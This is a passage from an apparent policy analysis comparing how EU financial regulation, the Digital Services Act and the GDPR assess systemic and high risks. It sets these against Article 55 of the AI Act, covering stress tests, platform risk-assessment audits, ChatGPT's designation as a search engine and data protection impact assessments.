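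Pr(Xᵢ ≤ VaRᵢ) = q

where Xᵢ is the loss of bank i. With q at 99% and weekly data, the bank loses more than its VaR in about one week in a hundred. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system, given a condition C at bank i:

Pr(Xₛ ≤ CoVaR(C) | C) = q

where Xₛ is the loss of the system. The bank's contribution is the difference between the system's value at risk when the bank is in distress and when it is in its normal state:

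ΔCoVaRᵢ = CoVaR(Xᵢ = VaRᵢ) − CoVaR(Xᵢ = medianᵢ)

If losses follow a joint normal distribution, this simplifies to

ΔCoVaRᵢ = z × ρᵢ × σₛ

where z is 2.33 for q = 99%, ρᵢ is the correlation between the bank's losses and the system's, and σₛ is the standard deviation of the system's losses. Suppose σₛ is 2% a week. A bank with a correlation of 0.8 adds 3.7 percentage points to the system's value at risk, and one with a correlation of 0.3 adds 1.4. The volatility of the bank's own losses does not appear in the formula. A supervisor who looked only at each bank's VaR might therefore worry about the wrong one.

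Real losses are not normally distributed, so researchers estimate CoVaR from past market prices. Twenty years of weekly data contain only about ten weeks in the worst 1%, which makes the estimates uncertain. CoVaR also does not establish causes. A bank may have a high CoVaR because its failure would hurt others, or because it suffers from the same shocks as they do.

Adrian and Brunnermeier found that a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR, calculated with data up to the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR during the crisis. This result is useful, but they ran the test afterwards, and it shows that the measure can predict its own later values, not that it can predict which banks will fail.

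### Stress tests

In an ordinary stress test, an authority describes a severe recession and each bank calculates how much capital it would have left. The European Banking Authority's 2025 test covered 64 banks with about three quarters of the EU's banking assets. The ESRB supplied the adverse scenario, in which the banks lost €547 billion and their average capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points to 12.1%. The rules required each bank to assume that its balance sheet would stay the same size, so no bank could sell assets and push down prices for the others. The combined results therefore include the banks' losses from the recession but not the further losses they would inflict on each other.

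A system-wide stress test tries to include firms' reactions to a shock as well as their losses. An authority sets the shock, and firms report their losses and what they would do next, such as selling bonds or asking a bank for cash. The authority adds up these plans, works out what would happen to prices and credit, and gives the results to the firms, which revise their plans. If ten funds each plan to sell €5 billion of bonds in a market that can absorb €20 billion, each plan looks feasible on its own, but the combined sales of €50 billion are more than the market can absorb.

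The Bank of England ran such a test in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds. It found that some funds expected to borrow more from banks than the banks intended to lend. No firm could have discovered this through its own assessment alone.

The record of stress tests is mixed. In the US test of 2009, supervisors found that 10 of the 19 largest banks needed about $75 billion more capital between them. Confidence recovered, although the government had also promised to provide any capital the banks could not raise. In Europe, Ireland's largest banks passed the test of July 2010, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the July 2011 test, which measured capital, but ran out of funding and needed a rescue in October.

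Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a traditional stress test tracks which banks owe money to which others. But if many banks rely on the same AI model and it fails, they can all be in trouble at once without owing each other anything.

### What the ESRB can and cannot do

The ESRB collects data from national authorities and the EU's financial supervisors. It normally receives totals that do not identify individual firms, and must give reasons when it requests data on a particular firm. It can issue warnings, which may be public or confidential, and recommendations for action. Under Article 17 of its regulation, recipients of a recommendation must report what they have done or justify their inaction, whereas recipients of a warning do not have to reply.

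The European Systemic Risk Board cannot fine a bank, set its capital requirement or order a government to act. Central bank governors hold most of the votes on its General Board, which needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a recommendation or publish a warning. In many countries, the central bank is also one of the authorities that would have to follow a recommendation.

These powers can be slow to take effect. In 2016, the ESRB warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. Three years later, it decided that six of them had not done enough and sent them recommendations. It had more success with a 2021 recommendation on cyber incidents, which led financial authorities to set up an EU-wide framework for coordinating their response.

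The ESRB's main intervention on AI also concerns cyber risk. *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) announced that the ESRB's General Board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The ESRB was concerned that banks run much of the same software. People who discover a serious flaw have often given the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing it. Attackers then needed time to turn the flaw into a working attack.

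According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the most advanced models can reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit a software flaw to much less than a day, partly by studying a newly released fix to find the flaw it repairs. A bank that installs the fix without full testing may crash its own systems, while one that tests first stays exposed for longer. Many banks could therefore suffer outages on the same day, even if each made a reasonable choice. The ESRB distinguishes this from a rise in separate attacks on individual banks, which becomes systemic only when the attacks together impair the financial system.

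The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) states that defensive efforts by individual entities "would be insufficient". It calls for a coordinated response from AI providers, software companies, financial institutions and authorities. The ESRB also promises a new assessment every quarter. Because it issued a warning rather than a recommendation, nobody is required to explain a failure to respond.

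The companies that make the models are also outside the remit of the ESRB and the EU's other macroprudential authorities because they are not financial institutions, and most are based outside the EU, as Cecchetti and colleagues note. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global financial risks, shares the ESRB's concern. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he urged firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through shared technology. Christine Lagarde, who chairs the ESRB, said in a speech that AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

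### Finance and the AI Act compared

| | Finance | Article 55 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Each bank, plus the loans, holdings and services that connect banks | Each model and its effects on the EU |
| Data | Standardised reports from many firms, and market prices | The provider's own tests and report, and answers to the Commission's requests |
| Measure | Mainly losses compared with capital | Risk tiers that each provider defines |
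| Responsible body | Supervisors for each bank; central banks and the ESRB for the system | The provider, under the AI Office; the scientific panel watches for risks at Union level |
| Remedy | Extra capital, limits on lending, halts in trading, emergency loans | Safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |

Hacker and colleagues report that two earlier studies, by Keller and colleagues and by Kutterer, compared the AI Act with financial regulation. Both suggest that the Act mostly treats risk at the level of the firm or sector rather than the system. On this view, lawmakers applied the term "systemic risk" to general-purpose models as a precaution under uncertainty, without identifying a threat to the stability of a defined system. Hacker and colleagues add that defining systemic risk by the capabilities of single models goes against decades of finance research, which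 focuses on how the parts of a system interact.

Cecchetti and colleagues also find the Act insufficient, but for a weaker reason. They describe it as focused on protecting individuals, a description that fits its rules on high-risk systems better than it fits Article 55. The ESRB's 2026 note on frontier models, by contrast, takes account of the extra duties for models with systemic risk. In it, the ESRB suggests that interpreting and enforcing the Act could address some of its concerns.

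Like the Act, financial regulation applies to individual firms, through measures such as the Basel surcharge and ordinary stress tests. But the Basel Committee calculates each bank's score from figures that all the banks report in the same form, so it can compare a bank with the rest of the market. An AI provider cannot make this comparison because it does not have its competitors' figures. The surcharge also requires a bank to hold more capital if its failure would do more harm to others, even if the bank is unlikely to fail. Article 55 has no equivalent requirement for a model on which half the market depends. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that authorities consider "skin-in-the-game" requirements, which would give AI providers a financial stake in the outcome.

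Financial supervisors also have better data on who depends on whom. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB warns that these registers might miss suppliers further down the chain and that some firms are exempt. A bank that buys fraud-detection software might list the software company but not the AI model inside the product. Such gaps matter because institutions can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks, according to European Central Bank research reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

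The two regimes also give their authorities different powers. The ESRB can warn about a danger that no single institution causes, as it did in June 2026, but it has to rely on others to act. The AI Office and the Commission can enforce the AI Act directly, but only against one provider at a time.

### Is there a common unit for AI harms?

The usual defence of the AI Act's approach is that financial losses can be measured in a common unit, unlike AI harms such as a manipulated election, a blackout or a loss of privacy. A loss of €3 billion reduces a bank's capital by the same amount whether it comes from mortgages or fraud, and a bank that runs out of capital is insolvent. A supervisor can therefore trace losses from one bank to the next and see where they stop.

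Carey gives another reason for this difference. Systemic risk in finance arises within a network of institutions and markets, whereas much of the risk from general-purpose AI arises where models interact with the rest of society. He describes these AI risks as speculative and diffuse, unlike well-documented financial crises. Hacker and colleagues similarly note that financial markets operate within relatively well-defined parameters of capital and regulation.

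This is a good argument against a single score for every harm AI could cause. It is a weaker argument against looking at the market as a whole, because a regulator can count how many banks or hospitals depend on one model without putting a price on anything. Some harms can also already be measured in money. If an AI-assisted attack closes a payment system, for example, the losses reduce banks' capital like any other losses.

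Financial regulators have also had to combine quantities that are hard to compare. The Basel Committee's indicators are all amounts of money, but a euro of payments and a euro of derivatives do not carry the same risk. The Committee converts each amount into a share of the total and gives the five categories equal weight. Equal weighting is a judgement, which supervisors accept partly because all five categories concern the same financial system. A regulator would find it much harder to defend a weighting of risks to elections against risks to power grids.

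## Systemic risk on large online platforms

Since 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks such as election interference and hate speech, which have no common unit of harm. Companies assess themselves, as under Article 55 of the AI Act, but under the DSA they must also publish their assessments. Several years of these assessments show how such a duty works in practice.

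### From 45 million users to a yearly assessment

Under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The extra duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company.

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers "any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from the design, functioning or use of a service "and its related systems". It contains no general definition of systemic risk. Instead, it lists four categories that every assessment must cover:

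- the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or offers of dangerous goods;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including free expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

Hacker and colleagues read the list as open-ended and cite legal scholars who include climate damage in it. A provider must also examine how its recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees), content moderation, advertising and use of data affect these risks.

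The provider must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks. When choosing the measures, the provider must consider their effect on fundamental rights, because a filter that removes hate speech will also remove some lawful speech.

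Under Article 37, the provider must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, and must respond publicly to the auditor's recommendations. Article 38 gives users a feed that does not rely on profiling, and Article 39 requires a public archive of advertisements. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and gives other researchers a right to data that is already public on the service.

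Some of these rules concern more than one company. National regulators meet in the European Board for Digital Services, which must publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks in the EU. In a crisis, Article 36 allows the Commission to order several providers at once to assess whether their services contribute to a serious threat to public security or public health. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have no equivalent of the yearly report or the crisis power.

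### What the published assessments contain

Companies completed their first assessments in 2023, but the public had to wait more than a year to read them. According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024), 19 of the 25 services then designated published an assessment for the first time between 22 November and 4 December 2024. The Commission had refused a request for a social media platform's 2023 assessment, and the European Ombudsman (2026) found maladministration in that case.

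The published assessments are hard to compare. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) examined the first two rounds from social media platforms and found that the platforms rate risks on different scales.

| Company | Levels of severity | Levels of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No scale | No scale |
| Snapchat | 3 | 3 |
| Pinterest | 4 | 4 |
| LinkedIn, TikTok and X | 5 | 4 |

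A severity of 3 is the most severe rating at Snapchat and the middle one at TikTok. The companies also use different criteria. X, for example, considers whether a harm can be undone, while Meta considers which groups suffer it.

Even a single company's ratings can be hard to interpret. Before safeguards, Facebook put child sexual abuse material in tier 5, hate speech in tier 4 and breaches of intellectual property in tier 2. After safeguards, it put all three in tier 2. Either Facebook's safeguards work best against the most harmful content, or the scale is too coarse to show the differences that remain.

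ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from 2023 to 2025. ECNL, a civil society organisation that works on civic freedoms, found that the platforms' later reports were better organised but had hardly improved in content, although each ran to more than 100 pages. TikTok, for instance, rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining which rights were most at risk.

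ECNL compared these assessments with figures that the companies publish elsewhere. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 moderation decisions after 483,750 complaints (51%). TikTok restored about 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints (about 43%), while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. ECNL objects that neither company's risk assessment seriously discusses why so many appeals succeed.

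TikTok's two figures could both be correct. If it removed 65 million items, 1.3 million mistakes would amount to only 2%, and people are more likely to appeal against a decision that is wrong. But users don't appeal against every mistake, so the true error rate could be higher. A good risk assessment would estimate how much higher, perhaps by rechecking a random sample of removals. X's evidence has a similar weakness. Users appealed against about 2% of the labels that restrict a post's reach and won 1% of those appeals. X took this to mean that the labels were about 99% accurate, but the figure covers only the labels that users appealed against.

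Two other civil society groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), examined how seven services assessed risks to elections and public debate. Their *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) reports no substantive progress between the first two published rounds of assessments. The companies mostly blamed "bad actors" and treated their own recommender systems as neutral tools that such people misuse. They listed many safeguards but gave no baseline against which to measure them. For example, a platform might report deleting 10,000 fake accounts before an election without estimating how many remained.

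These groups campaign for stricter enforcement, and they read only the public versions, from which companies may remove confidential material that the Commission can see. Still, *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), an academic study of 19 reports from 2023, also found large differences in depth, rigour and transparency.

The yearly overview has not solved the problem of comparison. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) based its second report on assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, along with audits and outside research. The report included some risks that the companies had missed but several independent experts had corroborated. But it did not rank the risks, judge whether any company had complied, or recommend any safeguard as good practice.

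Watolla criticised the first edition for summarising rather than assessing. She also objected that it covered only risks that had already materialised, but this seems to be a misreading, since the passage she quotes excludes an overview of such cases. Her main criticism is sound, but even a more ambitious board would struggle to combine scores on different scales, such as 3 out of 3 and 3 out of 5. Banking supervisors can add up their figures because every bank fills in the same form.

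### What the auditors concluded

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 audits from the first round. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them. The auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a safeguard. They had no accepted benchmark for judging whether the assessment was right.

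Only X received negative audit opinions on its duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors gave no opinion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating. They followed guidance from their industry group, which reasoned that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

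X's auditor, the consultancy FTI, did not follow this guidance. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X left borderline posts online but showed them to fewer people. It treated this policy only as a safeguard, whereas FTI expected it to consider the harm those posts could still do. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second audit. BDO gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation.

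The second round looked somewhat better overall. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate them (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Notify people of decisions on content they report (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

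Of the audit opinions on the notification duty, 43% were negative, compared with only 5% of those on the risk assessment duty. An auditor can check whether a company sent a notification on time, but it is much harder to prove that a risk assessment is wrong. KPMG, which audits platforms itself and so has an interest in how the audits look, attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the broad and subjective reading of Articles 34 and 35.

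The AI Act's Code of Practice has an advantage here because its outside evaluators test the model rather than only checking the paperwork. But AI providers can also choose their evaluators, and X's change of auditor shows how a company can use that freedom.

### Cases about poor or missing assessments

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the DSA. According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Five had reached preliminary findings and three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. The fine, imposed on X in December 2025, was €120 million for transparency breaches. Albert notes that the investigation into X's handling of systemic risk was still open at the time.

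The clearest case of a missing assessment is TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok launched it in France and Spain in 2024 without first assessing the risks, including addiction among children. The Commission opened proceedings that April. TikTok committed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August. The missing assessment was enough for the Commission to start a case, without proof that anyone had become addicted.

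In July 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products, because its October 2024 assessment relied on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. Test purchases suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across non-compliant goods, such as baby toys and small electronics. A preliminary finding does not establish a breach, and Temu can reply before the Commission decides.

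In its 2025 assessment, as quoted by the European Board for Digital Services, Temu acknowledged that some of its traders from outside the EU might not know EU product law. The quoted passage identifies a cause but gives no number of traders or unsafe products. KPMG found that Temu had not published an audit by December 2025.

In January 2026, the Commission began investigating Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into X, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether it sent the required report before launching them. The Commission also extended its older case on X's recommender systems to cover a switch to a Grok-based system.

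The Temu and Grok cases both started from harm that outsiders could see. The Commission could buy a toy and have it tested, and anyone could find the images on X. A regulator would find it harder to show that an AI provider had underestimated how useful its model would be to someone planning a biological attack, because the regulator could not wait for the harm to appear.

### Reach or capability, list or definition

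| | DSA | Article 55 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What counts as systemic | Four listed categories | A definition, plus four specified risks in the Code |
| How harm spreads | Among the users of a service | Through the products built on a model |
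| Outside check | Yearly audit | Under the Code, outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Who reads the results | The public, apart from confidential passages | Mainly the AI Office |
| Overview of the market | Yearly report by national regulators and the Commission | None required |

A threshold based on reach is easier to apply than one based on capability. Hacker and colleagues point out that it also keeps a platform under supervision for as long as it has enough users, even if its technology is far from the most advanced. But the number of users is a poor measure of the harm a single user could cause. A model with 100,000 users could help one of them attack a power grid, and the DSA would not cover that model.

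Because the DSA lists the risks to be assessed, a social network cannot exclude elections from its assessment on the ground that they are unrelated to its most advanced features. An AI provider, however, may conclude that a risk to elections does not meet the AI Act's definition. The DSA does not specify how large an effect must be to count as systemic. Hacker and colleagues also cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on a "convergence problem". Lawyers, engineers and social scientists can model the same risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor companies have a principled way to choose between the results. The platforms' different scales suggest that this problem also arises in practice.

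Publishing platforms' assessments has been useful, since ECNL could hardly have questioned TikTok's accuracy figures otherwise. The case for publishing AI assessments is weaker where the details could help an attacker, such as a description of how a model assists with pathogens. Most findings about discrimination or privacy do not carry that risk. The AI Office could still compare confidential results by asking every provider to report them in the same units.

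### When a platform contains a model

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) overlap when a company builds a general-purpose model into a service designated under the DSA. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that such a service meets the Act's risk duties if it meets the DSA's, unless significant systemic risks not covered by the DSA "emerge and are identified" in the model.

The word "identified" makes this exception partly circular. A provider that relies on the presumption has less reason to test its model for new risks, and it cannot identify risks it has not looked for. The DSA also does not require a company to measure how much its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Yet the DSA's categories are so broad that a company could argue that "public security" and "public health" already include such weapons, and that its yearly DSA assessment therefore covers them.

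There are good reasons to read the presumption narrowly. A recital cannot override Article 55, and this one covers models only to the extent that they are embedded in a designated service. Most providers also sell their models to other businesses, and a DSA assessment of a search engine would not cover a hospital's use of the same model.

The Commission wanted to give the DSA an even larger role. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have left advance investigations of such combined services entirely to its DSA team. The Omnibus that Parliament and Council adopted in 2026 left Article 55 unchanged, so the provider must still assess its model, regardless of which officials examine the combined service.

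Hacker and colleagues recommend a joint assessment in which the company examines how the model changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and whether the combination creates new ones. For Grok, the company would have examined how convincing the images were, how fast X's recommender system would spread them, and whether easy sharing would lead people to make more.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

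On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" because it can both answer users' questions and search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox on the same day, bringing the total to 28 services.

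The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT meets this definition when it looks up live websites, even though it writes a single answer rather than listing links as older search engines do. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this view by describing such a chatbot as a possible search engine.

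They also argue that ChatGPT works like a search engine even when it answers from its training alone, because it serves the same need for information. This is less convincing, since a model's parameters are not websites and an answer drawn from them usually can't be traced to a source. In practice, though, the two uses are hard to separate. ChatGPT itself determines when to search, which Lorente and Gardhouse report as 46% of queries, so it may search for one question in a conversation and answer the next from training alone.

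OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). That is more than three times the DSA threshold, but it excludes people who only chat. Whether OpenAI must also assess the chat function depends largely on whether it is a "related system" under Article 34 of the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that it is, but they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, a precedent that could point the other way.

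The Commission says the designation gives it powers to investigate the functions behind the service and, where applicable, any related system. A broad reading would fit that statement. It would also make more sense for users, because a teenager who becomes dependent on ChatGPT is unlikely to do so through web searches.

### The same service under two laws

OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's search service under the DSA. It must also assess the models behind that service under Article 55 of the AI Act if they count as models with systemic risk.

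| Possible harm | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A search answer gives the wrong date for an election | Covered as an effect on elections | Covered only if it meets the definition, which is doubtful |
| News sites lose readers because ChatGPT summarises their articles | Covered as an effect on media pluralism | Probably not covered |
| A teenager becomes dependent on the chatbot | Covered if chat is a related system | OpenAI must consider risks to public health but may find this one not systemic |
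| The model helps someone make a biological weapon | Arguably covered under public security | Covered, as one of the Code's four specified risks |
| A flaw in the model disrupts banks that built it into their software | Not covered | Covered if the flaw meets the definition |

The election example shows how differently the two laws can treat the same mistake. If 5% of the 159.1 million search users ask when to vote, and ChatGPT gives 1% of them the wrong date, about 80,000 people could miss the election. Under the DSA, OpenAI would have to assess this effect and might respond by linking to the official election website.

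Under the AI Act, OpenAI would first ask whether the risk is specific to its most advanced capabilities. If the previous model gave the wrong date 2% of the time, the new one has halved the number of misled voters. On the comparative reading of "specific", the risk would then fall outside the Article 55 assessment, even though 80,000 people still received the wrong date.

Timing can also cause problems, because OpenAI may replace the model behind ChatGPT several times between two yearly DSA assessments. It would need an extra assessment only if the change was likely to have a critical impact on the risks, and the DSA does not specify whether a new model counts as a new function. Albert found that auditors of at least three other services had asked for clearer internal rules on when to carry out an extra assessment, but had not proposed a threshold themselves. The AI Act's model report would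 be more up to date, but the team that assesses election risks under the DSA might not work with the team that tests the model for cyberattack risks.

Advertising falls almost entirely under the DSA. Shortly before the designation, OpenAI announced that it would let companies advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. It will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and keep a public archive of the advertisements. Testing the model alone would not show whether an advertiser can pay to appear next to an answer about medicines.

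### Errors that several services share

Suppose voters check the date with a second AI search service, which is also wrong 1% of the time. If the two services make mistakes independently, about 800 of the 8 million people who ask will get two wrong answers. If both services make the same mistake for the same people, 80,000 will. Each company would report a 1% error rate in either case, and neither law requires anyone to calculate the combined effect. Kim and colleagues' findings on shared errors suggest the true number would be between 800 and 80,000.

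Smaller services make the total risk harder to assess. A newspaper might build an election chatbot on OpenAI's model and attract two million readers. The DSA would not require the newspaper to assess systemic risk, because it has too few users. OpenAI would have to consider foreseeable uses of its model, but it might not know that the chatbot exists.

The yearly overview is too slow to help during an election campaign. The July 2026 report covers a period that ended on 16 February and draws mainly on what companies had already published. The Commission could act faster under Article 36, but only in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, and a wrong date in a chatbot's answer would probably not qualify.

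Researchers may come closest to seeing the combined effect. Once the duties apply, they can put the same thousand questions to ChatGPT and Google, record which mistakes the two share, and request internal data to find out how many people saw them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using data access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But Article 40 applies only to designated services, so researchers could not use it to demand the records of the newspaper's chatbot, even if it ran on the same model and gave the same wrong date.

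## Impact assessment in data protection law

A false statement about one person can be enough for an authority to act under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, whereas a wrong election date matters under the DSA because thousands of people may see it. The GDPR also requires organisations to assess some risks in advance, through a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

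### What Article 35 requires

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must carry it out.

The GDPR expressly requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them, large-scale processing of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. A supermarket chain would need one under the first category if it used software built on a general-purpose model to score 10,000 job applicants a year and automatically reject those with the lowest scores. For other cases, national authorities publish lists of processing that requires a DPIA, and their joint guidelines give nine criteria, such as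 new technology, combined datasets and vulnerable people. Processing that meets two of the nine usually needs a DPIA.

A DPIA must contain at least four things.

| Required content | In the supermarket's case |
|---|---|
| A description of the processing and its purposes | What the software reads, how it scores people, who sees the scores |
| An assessment of necessity and proportionality | Whether a less intrusive method, such as a short questionnaire, would work as well |
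| An assessment of the risks to the people concerned | Unfair rejection, leaked CVs |
| Measures against those risks | Human review of rejections, tests for bias, encryption |

If the chain has a data protection officer, it must ask for the officer's advice, but the chain remains responsible for the DPIA. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the chain may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. "Where appropriate", the chain must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, such as a trade union.

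If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the processing would break the law, and can take six more in complex cases. It can also prohibit the processing.

### Why a DPIA is easier to bound

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has drafted a common form for DPIAs, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). In it, the controller lists every type of data, with its purpose, recipients and retention period, and records what the assessment leaves out and why. Separate parts cover harm from processing that works as planned, such as an unfair score, and harm from accidents or attacks, such as a leak.

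A supermarket that uses AI in recruitment can complete a data protection impact assessment because it chose the purpose and knows whose data it will use. It must consider a wide range of harms, since "rights and freedoms" include non-discrimination and free expression as well as privacy, but only those its own recruitment could cause. The provider of the underlying model has to consider recruitment, hacking, medical advice and uses that no one has foreseen.

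These boundaries can also exclude people whose data the controller does not process. Article 35 requires a DPIA when there is a high risk to "natural persons", but the required contents refer to risks to "data subjects", the people whose data is processed. If an insurer analyses the records of a few residents and then raises prices for their whole neighbourhood, most of those who pay more may not be data subjects of the analysis.

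### How organisations carry out DPIAs

Organisations rarely publish their DPIAs, so researchers mostly depend on interviews and on documents that authorities request. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024) surveyed 72 of the EU's own institutions, which it oversees under a parallel regulation with similar rules. Of these, 31 had never carried out a DPIA. The EDPS asked the three largest institutions for their last ten DPIAs and the others for their last two, up to 168 in total, and received 79. It requested only DPIAs for cases in which the institution had decided not to consult the EDPS, so the sample is weak evidence about the processing that institutions themselves considered riskiest. The EDPS carried out the survey partly because institutions had rarely consulted it.

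*Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten, 2023) compares two focus groups of privacy professionals, one held four months before the GDPR took effect and the other 18 months after. The professionals still had no agreed definition of privacy, and had shifted towards talking about data protection instead. This may make assessments easier to complete, because a company can more easily check whether its files are encrypted than whether people feel watched.

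More recent interviews suggest that the problems persist. The privacy professionals interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) described low adherence to established DPIA methods and neglect of data subjects' interests. They also discussed basing the fundamental rights assessments that the AI Act requires of some users of high-risk systems on DPIAs, but worried about "assessment fatigue". Interviews show what professionals perceive, so counting how many DPIAs omit data subjects' views would provide stronger evidence.

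Hansen, Runge and colleagues found that organisations often do not adequately assess processes that involve several parties. AI usually involves several parties. For example, a supermarket chain might buy its software from one company, which rents a model from another, and neither the chain nor its supplier may know how the model was trained.

### Changes in 2026

The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced the draft DPIA template in April and opened a consultation that ran until 9 June. National authorities are then to adopt the template as their only form or as a model for their own. According to Digital Policy Alert, each DPIA would end in a formal decision to approve the processing, approve it with conditions, reject it or refer it to the authority.

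A larger reform, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, is still pending. It would amend the GDPR and is in a part of the Digital Omnibus package separate from the AI amendments adopted in 2026. One EU list of processing that needs a DPIA would replace the national lists, and a second EU list would name processing that does not. The proposal would also introduce a common DPIA template and method. The EDPB would draft the lists, template and method, but the Commission could change them before adopting them.

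EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, supports common rules but fears that giving the Commission the final decision would politicise technical assessments. According to Lexgo, the EDPB and the EDPS also want the EDPB to have the final decision. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, would let the EDPB establish the lists and the method itself.

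The Council announced its agreed position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until Parliament also has a position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In November, the French human rights organisation LDH published *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), in which it and the other signatories urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. Article 35 stays as it is until the legislators agree.

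### One man falsely accused of murder

In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT had falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The answer also contained true details, including his home town.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have false data corrected or erased. The man could complain without showing that anyone else had suffered. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. Correcting a model is harder than correcting a database because the false sentence is not stored in one place. A filter on the man's name would stop the accusation, but it would also block true answers about him and anyone who shares his name.

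His rights help him more than a DPIA would have, because before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI could have foreseen that it would falsely accuse someone of a crime, but not that it would accuse him. A DPIA can lead to safeguards that make such errors rarer, but he can use a complaint to get this particular error addressed.

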